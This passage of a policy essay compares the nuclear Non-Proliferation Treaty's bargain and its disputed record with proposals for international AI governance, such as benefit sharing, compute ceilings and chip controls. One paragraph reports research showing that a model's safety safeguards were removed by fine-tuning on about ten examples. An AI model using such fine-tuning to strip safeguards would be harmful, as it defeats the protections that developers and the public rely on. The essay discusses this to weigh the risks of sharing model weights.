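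Controls on people are harder to defend as a refusal to export. The order of June 2026 was at least a refusal to sell to users in places like Toronto, although the government had overruled a willing seller. But a Canadian on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office could have used the model without anything crossing a border. The right to keep goods at home does not explain why she lost access while the American at the next desk could lawfully use the model. The government would need a reason to think she posed a greater risk. By moving to the United States, she accepted that she would have to obey many laws she cannot vote on, but most of those laws treat her and her colleague alike.

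### What say the UN gives other states

The UN offers other governments a modest part in discussing AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The experts serve as individuals, not government representatives, and their reports are not meant to prescribe policy. Every government can speak in the dialogue, but the dialogue makes no binding decisions. Both bodies exclude military uses, a main stated reason for the US chip controls, and neither has power over export licences. In a November 2026 essay for *Time*, *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) still described the rest of the world as having little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

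Resolution 2028 was not binding either, but it influenced the Nonproliferation Treaty because the superpowers needed non-nuclear states to sign for the treaty to be useful. That gave Mexico bargaining power. The US can restrict its own exports without anyone's signature, though it needs help from fellow suppliers such as Japan and the Netherlands. It would have to bargain with more countries to do something it cannot do alone, such as limit the models that other countries train for themselves. For now, foreign governments can send the Commerce Department comments on the November rule, which is already in force.

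## Whether the promised exchange was honoured, and whether AI could have one

In return for giving up the bomb, the non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV) and negotiations on disarmament (Article VI). They had to forgo nuclear weapons at once and accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers could keep theirs until later negotiations succeeded.

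### The Baruch Plan

The US had proposed a similar sequence two decades earlier. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. The authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with the uranium mines, and no state could use a Security Council veto to shield a violator from punishment. The US, which had about nine bombs at the time, would stop making them and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

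Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. States would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and then work out the controls.

Each order put the risk on one side. If the Americans disarmed first and the controls never came, they would have given up their bombs for nothing. If the Soviets opened their mines and laboratories first and the Americans then found reasons to delay, the Soviets would have lost their chance of a bomb while the Americans still had several. Neither government was negotiating purely on principle. The US tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks, and Soviet scientists were already working on a Soviet bomb. In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb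 in 1949.

The Baruch Plan was in one way fairer than the NPT. It would have eliminated all national nuclear arsenals, and an authority with real powers would have been in place by the time the US had to disarm. The NPT also let the nuclear powers disarm last, but it created no such authority.

### What the five have done since 1968

When the treaty opened for signature, the world had somewhat under 40,000 nuclear warheads. The total rose for another 18 years, to a peak of about 70,300 in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists. SIPRI's count for January 2026, about 12,187, is 83% below that peak.

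The nuclear-weapon states are entitled to cite this large reduction. But the US and Russia made nearly all of it, mostly in the decade or so after the Cold War ended, and it has almost stopped. SIPRI's total for January 2025 was 12,241, only 54 higher. Much of the recent decline comes from the two countries dismantling warheads they had already retired. China's arsenal is growing, and SIPRI estimates that it rose from about 410 warheads in January 2023 to about 600 two years later.

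There is also no longer a treaty limiting the two largest arsenals. New START, the last one, limited the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Britain, France and China have never accepted a treaty limit on the size of their arsenals. China says the US and Russia should first come down much closer to its own level. The dispute over who should go first dates back 80 years to the Baruch Plan.

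### Two readings of Article VI

Whether this record breaks the treaty depends on what Article VI requires. On the stricter reading, states must achieve disarmament. The International Court of Justice took this view in its 1996 advisory opinion, which describes a duty to achieve "a precise result" by negotiating in good faith. The opinion is not binding, and the General Assembly had asked the court about the threat or use of nuclear weapons, not about Article VI.

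On the narrower reading, states need only negotiate sincerely. Christopher Ford, then a US nonproliferation envoy, defended this view in 2007. The drafting history supports it, since the superpowers refused Mexico's stronger wording and Dean Rusk told Japan that the US would not accept disarmament as a legal requirement. Later events support the broader reading. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states joined a consensus document containing an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and lawyers may use later agreements between the parties to interpret a treaty. Whether a conference document of that kind counts as such an agreement is disputed.

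Under the court's reading, a Britain eager to disarm would still be in breach if Russia refused, because no state can conclude a negotiation by itself. It seems fairer to hold each state responsible for its own part, which means making serious offers, attending talks and not blocking them.

Even by that test, the five have done badly for some time. The 2000 document listed 13 steps towards disarmament. *A Moral Argument for the Mass Defection of Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (Doyle, 2017) describes how the non-nuclear states secured these steps as a remedy after the nuclear powers failed to act on their promises of 1995, and how the George W. Bush administration abandoned the steps after September 2001. One step was to preserve the treaty limiting missile defences, which the US left in 2002. Another was to bring the test-ban treaty into force, but the US has never ratified it and Russia withdrew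 its ratification in 2023. Talks on ending the production of bomb material have not begun, though much of the blame lies with Pakistan, which is outside the NPT and has blocked them for years.

The broken-bargain charge is weak against the US and Russia for the years between 1987 and 2010, when they reached real agreements, but much stronger for the years since. Britain, France and China have not negotiated any reductions, although Britain and France made substantial cuts on their own after the Cold War.

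### Taking the complaint to court

The Marshall Islands, where the US exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, asked the International Court of Justice to rule on the matter in 2014, filing claims against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, so the cases against the other six could not go ahead without their consent.

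In October 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases without ruling on disarmament. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, because the country had not made its accusation clear enough to the three governments beforehand. The judges split eight to eight on the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. A US appeals court threw out a parallel suit in 2017, partly because it thought judges could not enforce Article VI. No court has therefore heard the broken-bargain charge on its merits, which is a defect in the treaty whichever side is right. The Security Council can punish a non-nuclear state for breaking its promises, but a non-nuclear state has almost nowhere to take a complaint about Article VI.

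### The ban treaty

Many non-nuclear states gave up waiting for disarmament and wrote their own treaty. In July 2017, 122 of them adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021. It forbids all its parties to possess nuclear weapons, so it has no privileged class. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and none has joined.

The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) opened in New York on 30 November 2026. Governments there sought ways to verify disarmament and help communities harmed by nuclear use and testing, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, reports nine decisions by consensus and counts 101 states that support the treaty, a figure that seems to include some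 that have signed but not ratified it.

The ban treaty has not removed any warheads, but it weakens one defence of the five recognised nuclear states, which is that nobody has managed to organise the negotiations Article VI calls for. The non-nuclear states organised negotiations, and the five refused to attend. The five could fairly say that a ban drafted without the countries that own the weapons was never likely to work, but good faith would then require them to propose something better.

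### Three failed review conferences

The NPT's own review conferences, held about every five years, are supposed to check whether members are keeping their promises. The last three ended without an agreed outcome. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) gives the immediate causes:

- In 2015 the US blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.
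- In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.
- In 2026 the US insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and complained that the draft no longer condemned the US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

In May 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that delegates would not agree, so he never put the eight-page draft to them. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

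None of the three conferences collapsed over disarmament itself, so their failures are poor evidence that the nuclear-weapon states have broken their word on it, though people often cite them as such. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. That advice would be hard on the Arab states, which accepted the treaty's permanent extension in 1995 partly in return for a resolution on the Middle East. For them, the 2015 failure broke that bargain, which was separate from the one in Article VI.

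Even a successful conference would not have settled much. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (November 2026) found members still divided over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

### Does a breach release the other side?

Doyle thinks the five nuclear-weapon states have captured the treaty, and he considers this legally and morally intolerable. He concludes that the non-nuclear states should all leave the treaty together.

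The law gives only limited support to the idea that one side's breach frees the other. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach lets the remaining parties suspend or end a treaty if they all agree. A state acting alone can suspend its obligations towards the violator if the breach has specially affected it. It can suspend them more generally only if the breach radically changes every party's position. The drafters wrote that last rule with disarmament treaties in mind, where one party's secret arming endangers all the rest. A failure to disarm is different because it leaves a non-nuclear state facing the same five arsenals it faced when it signed. The non-nuclear states also made the Nonproliferation Treaty permanent in 1995, after 25 years of slow progress on disarmament, so it would be awkward for them to claim now that the breach had freed them all along.

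Egypt owes its promise not to build a bomb to Jordan and Greece as well as to the US. Jordan and Greece have no bombs to dismantle, so even if the US breaks its word, that hardly gives Egypt a moral right to break its word to them.

Doyle's proposal partly avoids this objection, because states that leave together can release each other. They would not have to arm afterwards, since they could all join the ban treaty and keep the same restraint without the NPT's division of states into two classes. But most of their inspection agreements last only as long as they belong to the NPT, so they would need new ones quickly, and any state that wanted a bomb would have an ideal opportunity to escape its commitments. The nuclear-weapon states would also be free of their duties under Article VI. A mass departure would be a strong protest against their arsenals but would do little to reduce them.

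Any member can lawfully withdraw on three months' notice, so the argument about release matters mostly in judging how much blame a departing state deserves. It can't excuse a state that stays in the treaty and cheats.

### Peaceful technology

Suppliers have a better record on Article IV, at least in volume. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. But the benefits were uneven, since only about 30 countries run nuclear power stations and many others have received mainly help with medicine, farming and training. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), which proposes an AI agreement on the nuclear model, acknowledges that some in the Global South feel the IAEA's benefit-sharing programmes have fallen short.

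Fuhrmann's main and more troubling finding, in a 2009 article and his 2012 book *Atomic Assistance*, is that countries that received civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced security threats. Aid trains engineers and builds facilities, which makes a bomb easier to attempt, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to try. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the US.

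But most recipients of civilian aid never started a weapons programme, and some that did may have sought the aid because they already wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann tried to account for this, but it is hard to rule out with so few cases. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. He suggested that a power programme attracts foreign scrutiny and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. The two findings are partly compatible, because Fuhrmann counted many kinds of aid besides power stations.

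If Fuhrmann is right, the exchange undermines itself, because suppliers reward a country for giving up the bomb with some of the skills needed to build one. That gives suppliers a decent reason to limit what they share about enrichment and reprocessing. But they could also cite it when acting out of self-interest, and recipients can't easily tell the difference.

The attacks on Iran in June 2025 prompted a newer complaint. Dawn's *What the attack on Iran’s nuclear sites means for the non-proliferation regime* asks why states would accept safeguards if others can bomb the facilities under inspection. The treaty does not promise anyone protection from attack, and Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, far beyond what a power station needs. Still, a government might reasonably have assumed that opening a plant to inspectors made an attack on it less likely.

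### Proposals for an exchange over AI

The US has restricted AI chips without promising much in return. Several authors have proposed a fuller exchange, usually with the nuclear bargain in mind. O'Keefe modelled "Chips for Peace" on President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, in which Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits (especially with poorer members), and working together to keep chips and high-risk models from states that stayed outside. A member that broke the safety rules could lose access to hardware and software.

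O'Keefe wants the states receiving the benefits to help design the package from the start. They could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. The wealthier members would have to accept safety rules too, whereas the NPT makes safeguards compulsory only for non-nuclear states.

Others have proposed similar arrangements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would track their most advanced chips and follow an international agency's safeguards, while outsiders would lose access to such chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) surveys further versions. In 2024 Klein and Patrick examined the NPT's conditional access to technology as a model for AI, and in 2025 Robinson called for a new "Grand Bargain" that would begin with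 talks between the US and China and produce an international AI agency by 2028.

These plans assume that countries would give something up for access to AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that the market will spread AI's benefits anyway. By January 2025 most countries could use the leading American chatbots, and prices were falling fast. If a company would have sold a country the service anyway, a promise to sell it offers that country little in return. A government could make the promise valuable by threatening to cut off sales to countries that refuse the exchange, but then the exchange starts to look like coercion, which Dennis and colleagues list among the risks.

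Price is still a barrier for some. In early 2025, moderate use of an advanced model through its developer's programming interface cost about $18 a month, which Dennis and colleagues put at 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access. A subsidy, or money for cables and electricity, would therefore be a real contribution. But governments have a poor record of paying for such aid. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries met the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

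### American and Chinese offers

The offers governments have made so far serve their own strategies. In 2024 the US launched a Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with pledges of $100 million, a tenth of what Dennis and colleagues thought a single frontier training run might cost by 2027. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to help other countries get useful AI applications, partly to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning their own computing power for building the most advanced models. It also recommended building data centres with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, under safeguards that would stop those countries from overtaking the US. A country that accepted such help would get useful tools and be less likely to become a competitor. Such offers are therefore open to the entrenchment charge, much like proposals for nuclear fuel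 banks.

Some governments accept American terms willingly. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar joined the same US-led AI framework within 48 hours, according to *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an enthusiastic opinion piece in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune.

China presents itself as the more generous partner. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 makes "shared benefits" one of three principles and includes support for AI infrastructure, products and services in developing countries. In 2024 it sponsored a UN resolution on building AI capacity, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. None of this legally obliges China to deliver anything. Chinese companies have also published the weights of strong models, including DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and anyone can download and keep them. A government worried about losing access overnight, as users of Fable 5 did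 in June 2026, may prefer these models to a subsidised American subscription.

Wiaterek and Snoeij observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that this rivalry strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. Competition between suppliers helps poorer countries that want technology, but it makes an exchange of access for restraint much harder to arrange. O'Keefe warned that his plan might have to compete with looser Chinese offers. A government has little reason to accept American safety rules in return for a model if it can download a nearly equivalent one from China without conditions.

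### When one model does everything

A nuclear supplier can provide many peaceful benefits without handing over the means to make a bomb. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons use about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. Radioactive isotopes for a cancer clinic are even further from a weapon. A general-purpose AI model has no such measurable gap between peaceful and harmful uses. The same weights can be used to teach a student chemistry or to help someone make a poison, depending on the request and any safeguards the developer has added.

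Those safeguards are easy to remove. Gomes cites experiments by Qi and colleagues, who broke a model's safeguards by training it further on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this both to a model with published weights and to one that OpenAI ran on its own servers but let customers modify. Gomes concludes that the equalising potential of open weights is "inseparable" from their danger.

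A leading country could still share AI in several forms, and each puts the risk of betrayal in a different place.

| What the leader shares | What the recipient gains | If the leader breaks its promise | If the recipient breaks the safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the leader's servers | Answers and finished work | The recipient loses everything at once | The leader can cut it off |
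| Weights | A model it can run and adapt itself | The recipient keeps the model but gets no newer ones | It can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy |
| Chips | The ability to train models of its own | The recipient keeps the chips until they are obsolete | It can train whatever the chips allow |
| Money | Anything it can buy | Payments stop | It keeps what it has spent, but gains no dangerous model directly |

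An exchange over AI would face the same problem as the Baruch Plan. Providing access through servers is the safest option for the leader but the riskiest for a recipient that has given up its own AI programme, which it could not quickly rebuild. Dennis and colleagues warn that a sudden withdrawal of access could leave such a country more dependent than before. Giving the recipient model weights or chips shifts the risk to the leader, and O'Keefe worries that a state could leave the agreement and keep them.

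Fuhrmann's finding also applies more to some forms of AI aid than to others. If civilian nuclear aid leads to weapons programmes by building skills and facilities, the closest equivalents in AI are chips and training courses. A country would learn much less about building a model by subscribing to a finished one. A cautious supplier would therefore be least willing to share the forms of aid that would do most for a country's independence.

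Sharing money avoids much of this difficulty, since a country can benefit from AI's profits without holding the technology. Dennis and colleagues discuss a "windfall clause", under which companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. A company can easily make that promise while the profits are hypothetical but may regret it later, much as the nuclear-weapon states found it easier to promise disarmament than to carry it out. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to its nonprofit, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, by which time it was worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

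Technical controls might make it safer to share hardware. Gomes proposes chips that record large training runs in a way owners cannot forge. Regional bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN would check the records, so countries receiving chips would help run the inspections. Older chips would remain outside the system for years, and O'Keefe cautions that nobody knows how well such mechanisms would resist a determined government.

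### What an Article VI for AI would require

An exchange that gave other countries access to AI but left the leading countries free to build anything would have a counterpart to Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but none to Article VI. The leading countries would also need to accept some limit on themselves. A limit on what they build next is more plausible than abolition, which is the wrong model because people use frontier AI mostly for ordinary work and would lose a great deal if it had to be deleted.

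*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. It mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible first ceiling, to be enforced through chip registers, production quotas and hardware designed not to exceed it. The proposal borrows the NPT's idea of trading limits on dangerous capabilities for safe access to beneficial ones. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a panel of experts would have to keep revising the ceiling. Whoever controlled the panel would have great power over everyone else's AI industry.

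A ceiling has an advantage over disarmament because it would bind every country from the same moment, so the leaders would not have to destroy anything before others had complied. If inspectors could see the large data centres, they could also tell fairly clearly whether the leaders had kept their promise. Nuclear disarmament has no comparable test until the last warheads are gone.

The history of Article VI suggests that such a clause would also need deadlines, inspectors who can enter the leaders' facilities as well as everyone else's, and a body that can hear complaints against the leaders. It would also have to bind governments. O'Keefe notes that his plan works best if private companies do most frontier development, because states may find it harder to regulate their own military projects than to regulate a private firm. A treaty that restrained OpenAI but exempted the Pentagon and the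 Chinese army would not cover the models that other countries have most reason to fear.

Companies have sometimes promised restraint unilaterally. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing and help that rival. This is an unusual offer for a company, and it goes further than Article VI, which does not require one nuclear power to help another win. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival was close enough and safe enough, so the promise is unlikely ever to make it give up anything against its will.

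The nearest thing to a joint commitment by American AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to a December 2026 Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due.

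The accord has deadlines, which Article VI lacks, and auditors could give outsiders a better view of the companies than anyone has of most nuclear arsenals. But it is otherwise much weaker. Article VI is a legal duty that 191 parties accepted and can invoke against each other, though it has done them little good. The accord is a voluntary arrangement between American companies and their own government. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that many international initiatives also rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The accord's deadlines concern how carefully the companies work and don't limit how powerful their models may become. The accord also makes no promise to foreign governments, so a government asked to give up its own frontier AI would have no commitment to rely on in return.

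## The reply that preventing catastrophe outweighs fairness

A defender of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can admit that the nuclear powers broke their side of the bargain and still want other states to keep theirs. On this view, the treaty's main benefit is that it lowers the chance of nuclear war by limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had chaired a National Security Council committee on nonproliferation under President Jimmy Carter, defended the treaty along these lines in a 1985 article, *NPT: The Logic of Inequality*.

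### How an unequal rule could help the states it binds

The reasoning has five steps:

1. Each additional state with nuclear weapons makes it more likely that someone will use them, deliberately or by accident.
2. The harm would reach people far beyond the states that chose to arm.
3. Every state, armed or not, therefore has an interest in keeping the number low.
4. The present nuclear powers will not disarm soon, so the real choice is between the current number and a larger one.
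5. A state without nuclear weapons is then safer under an unequal rule that its neighbours also keep than under an equal freedom to arm.

This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that an inequality can be just if it makes the worst-off better off than they would be without it. The rule protects the non-nuclear states too, so they don't have to sacrifice themselves for humanity.

Nye (2022) still held this view after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, writing that all countries would gain more in the long term from a strong nonproliferation regime than from their own arsenals. Ukraine is the hardest case for this view. In 1994 it agreed to return its Soviet warheads to Russia in exchange for assurances from Russia, Britain and the US that they would respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea 20 years later. Nye thinks it too simple to say that the warheads would have kept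 Ukraine safe, and he has a point, since Moscow held the codes needed to launch them. But the regime could benefit nearly every other country and still leave Ukraine much worse off.

In *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011), Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation envoy, makes a bolder argument that does not require every state to gain. He observes that states have always tried to keep new weapons to themselves. Byzantine emperors guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an early flamethrower fuel, and as far as he knows their rivals wanted it but never called the secrecy unfair. Nuclear weapons differ because they could destroy civilisation. Ford thinks this danger makes the complaint about fairness irrelevant, writing that "non-catastrophe entirely trumps accusations of 'unfairness'".

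The Byzantine comparison is incomplete because the emperors never asked their neighbours to sign a promise not to make Greek fire, whereas non-nuclear states that join the NPT must promise not to make nuclear weapons. States asked for such a promise usually want to negotiate its terms.

Ford also poses a dilemma for advocates of disarmament, many of whom say that nuclear weapons have no real use. If they are right, he argues, a state loses nothing by going without the weapons. If the weapons are useful, their owners will be hard to persuade to give them up. But a weapon can give each owner an advantage over its rivals and still leave all of them in more danger than if nobody had it. A state can therefore resent being at a disadvantage and also want the weapon abolished, without contradicting itself.

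Even if preventing catastrophe comes first, fairness still matters wherever the two do not conflict. The danger of nuclear war may justify forbidding new arsenals, but it does not explain why inspections are voluntary for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, or why Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. Inspecting those states' civilian plants would not make war more likely. Ford's argument therefore answers the unequal-treatment charge against the ban on new arsenals, but not most of the other complaints.

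### Waltz's case for a slow spread

The whole defence depends on the claim that the danger grows as more states acquire nuclear weapons. The scholar William Walker, quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, asked how anyone could say that some states' weapons help to avoid war while other states' weapons make it more likely. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, thought no one could defend that distinction.

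In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) rejects the common view that every new nuclear state adds to the chance of nuclear war. He argues that governments go to war when they expect to gain more than they lose. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s because they expected an easy victory over Russia. No government can expect an easy victory over a country that might destroy its cities in return, and even a small chance of retaliation deters an attack. A state that can retaliate also has less need to seize territory as a buffer. Waltz found it odd that people looked back on 35 years without nuclear war and predicted that the next nuclear states would behave worse than the first.

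Waltz thought a gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than a rapid one because it gave governments time to get used to them. He also thought it was better than no spread, because for some countries, he argued, the alternative was a ruinous conventional arms race and perhaps a conventional war. He concluded that the US should oppose some nuclear programmes and quietly accept others. This would not have ended the double standard, since the US would still have been choosing which countries' programmes to accept. But if Waltz was right about deterrence, the treaty's inequality loses its main justification.

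The historical record only partly supports Waltz. Bass counts five cases in which a state without nuclear weapons attacked one that had them, including China's attack on American forces in Korea in 1950, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 and Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons. Some scholars think Pakistan's new weapons encouraged its army to start the fighting, because it expected fear of escalation to hold India back. Waltz's supporters can point out that all these wars stayed limited, but a theory that counts both peace and limited wars as successes is hard to test until a disastrous war occurs.

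Both sides also cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Waltz takes it as evidence that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, but President John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

### Sagan's answer

In *More Will Be Worse*, Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, replies that states do not control nuclear weapons in the way Waltz imagines. He agrees that the prospect of retaliation would deter a perfectly rational government. But armed forces handle the weapons, and like other large organisations they follow routines, protect their own interests and lose sight of wider goals.

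He sets out three conditions for stable deterrence. A state that already has the bomb must not attack a rival that is still building one. Each side's weapons must be able to survive a first strike. Weapons must not go off by accident or without authorization.

Sagan argues that military organisations can undermine all three. Officers tend to think war is inevitable in the long run, so they are more likely than civilians to conclude that it is better to fight now than later. They also prefer offensive plans, which let them choose the time and place, and they leave postwar problems to politicians. Civilian control can check these habits, but several states seeking the bomb had military governments or weak civilian ones. Sagan tests his theory first on the US, where civilian control is strong, and argues that problems found there are likely to be worse elsewhere.

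Hugh Gusterson criticised Western fears about the bomb in poorer countries for assuming that their leaders were too immature to be trusted with it. Sagan's argument avoids this objection because he expects trouble even under sensible leaders, whose armed forces do not always do what is best for the country. He still distinguishes between states, but based on how they control their armed forces, which a country can change and outsiders can examine.

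Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate "a completely unfair fight", since Waltz's theory must never fail and a single disaster would vindicate Sagan. That is fair for a disaster nobody could undo, but it leaves out the conventional wars that nuclear weapons may have prevented. Bass suggests that some people would accept a 1% chance of nuclear war to avoid a 99% chance of conventional attack, but that no sensible person would make the trade if both chances were 50%. He finds the choice much harder when the chances are 20% and 60% respectively. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so Sagan's case rests partly on caution. That seems reasonable given the harm a mistake would do, though it does not prove Waltz wrong.

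### Kennedy's forecast

Defenders of nonproliferation often cite a prediction that did not come true. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, Kennedy (1963) said that without a treaty banning nuclear tests, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Waltz counted only seven in 1980, including India and Israel, and there are nine today.

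*Nonproliferation After North Korea* (Nye 2006) cites Kennedy's warning as a sign that governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons better than anyone might have expected. The spread has been slower than Kennedy feared, but that does not show how much the NPT contributed.

Kennedy was describing a possibility while trying to win support for a test ban, five years before the NPT opened for signature. The gap between the number of nuclear-armed states he warned of and the number that emerged therefore does not measure what the treaty achieved.

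Many countries that could have built the bomb may never have wanted it. Waltz cites an estimate by Nye that more than 40 could have made nuclear weapons by about 1980. He took the fact that few did as evidence that countries were themselves hesitant, not that American pressure had worked. Many felt safe enough already. Others relied on an ally, and an alliance can discourage a country from building a bomb even without a nonproliferation treaty. South Korean officials, for example, thought they would lose more in American support than they would gain from a bomb.

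The treaty's record with determined governments is mixed. Four states have acquired nuclear weapons since the original five. Three of them never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. Bass lists Iran, Iraq, Romania, South Korea and Syria as other members that broke their commitments with secret programmes, though none of them has nuclear weapons today.

The NPT probably helped. A government is more willing to forgo the bomb if inspectors can verify that its neighbours are doing the same, and other countries can organise against a secret programme more easily when it breaks a promise. Preventing one arsenal may also prevent others. Nye (2024), in *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back*, reports a widespread fear that an Iranian bomb would lead Saudi Arabia and perhaps others to seek one. But measuring the treaty's effect would require knowing which members would have armed without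 it, and many of the first to sign had no prospect of building a bomb anyway.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates what the catastrophe argument requires. Suppose each nuclear-armed state has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster every year, whatever the others do. Each state then has a 99.5% chance of getting through the year safely, and the chance that nine states all do so is 0.995⁹, or about 95.6%. That leaves a 4.4% chance of at least one disaster. With *n* states and a yearly risk of *p* from each, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

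| Nuclear-armed states | Yearly risk from each | Yearly risk of at least one disaster | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5% | 4.4% | 90% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 11.8% | 99.8% |
| 2, racing each other | 6.1% | 11.8% | 99.8% |
| 9, under more strain | 1.4% | 11.9% | 99.8% |

If every state is equally careful, keeping the number of nuclear-armed states at nine rather than 25 cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe by more than half. But two states in a reckless race are as dangerous as 25 calmer ones. Restriction therefore makes the world safer only if it doesn't raise the risk from each remaining holder enough to cancel the benefit. With these numbers, the benefit of stopping at nine disappears once the yearly risk from each state reaches about 1.4%.

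Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can raise the risk of catastrophe. A nuclear power may start a war by bombing a rival's reactors before the rival can build a weapon. It may also persuade an ally not to build nuclear weapons by promising to defend it. That promise could draw the nuclear power into a nuclear war over the ally's territory, but it might just as well prevent one.

Waltz would dispute the assumption that the risk from each state stays the same as more states acquire nuclear weapons. For 25 states to be as safe as nine, the yearly risk from each would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.18%, which he might think deterrence could achieve. Sagan would expect new nuclear states to pose a higher risk than the old ones. The table also treats each state's risk as independent, although a war needs at least two sides. Nine states make 36 possible pairs of enemies and 25 make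 300, so the danger could grow faster than the table suggests. However, most pairs, such as Britain and France, have no quarrel.

### What the argument implies for existing arsenals

In the 50-year column, even nine careful states would have about a 90% chance of causing a disaster, which is a problem for anyone who uses this argument to defend the present nuclear powers. The real risk may be far lower, but any constant yearly risk adds up over time. If nuclear weapons are too dangerous for a tenth state to have, that danger is also a reason to reduce the number of nuclear states below nine.

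Sagan accepts this. He compares the superpowers' survival of the Cold War to a walk across thin ice, and he does not think Russia and America can safely continue as they have. He wants them to adopt the safer habits of new nuclear states, with very small arsenals and warheads stored apart from their missiles, rather than teach those states to keep large arsenals ready to launch.

Bass goes further and would excuse a nuclear arsenal only in a supreme emergency, when a state faces an enemy like Nazi Germany and has tried every other reasonable means of defence. The excuse would last only until the emergency ends. He thinks this standard would probably rule out every strategic arsenal in the world today. The Soviet threat that was supposed to justify the American arsenal ended in 1991.

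Ford concedes that whether anyone should have nuclear weapons is a real moral issue, but he sets it aside. He could argue that disarming might be dangerous too, because in a crisis the first country to rebuild its arsenal could threaten all the others. That is a serious worry about giving up the last few warheads, but hardly a reason to keep thousands. The argument also depends on evidence about risk, and the nuclear powers should have to provide that evidence for their own arsenals, just as they demand it of newcomers.

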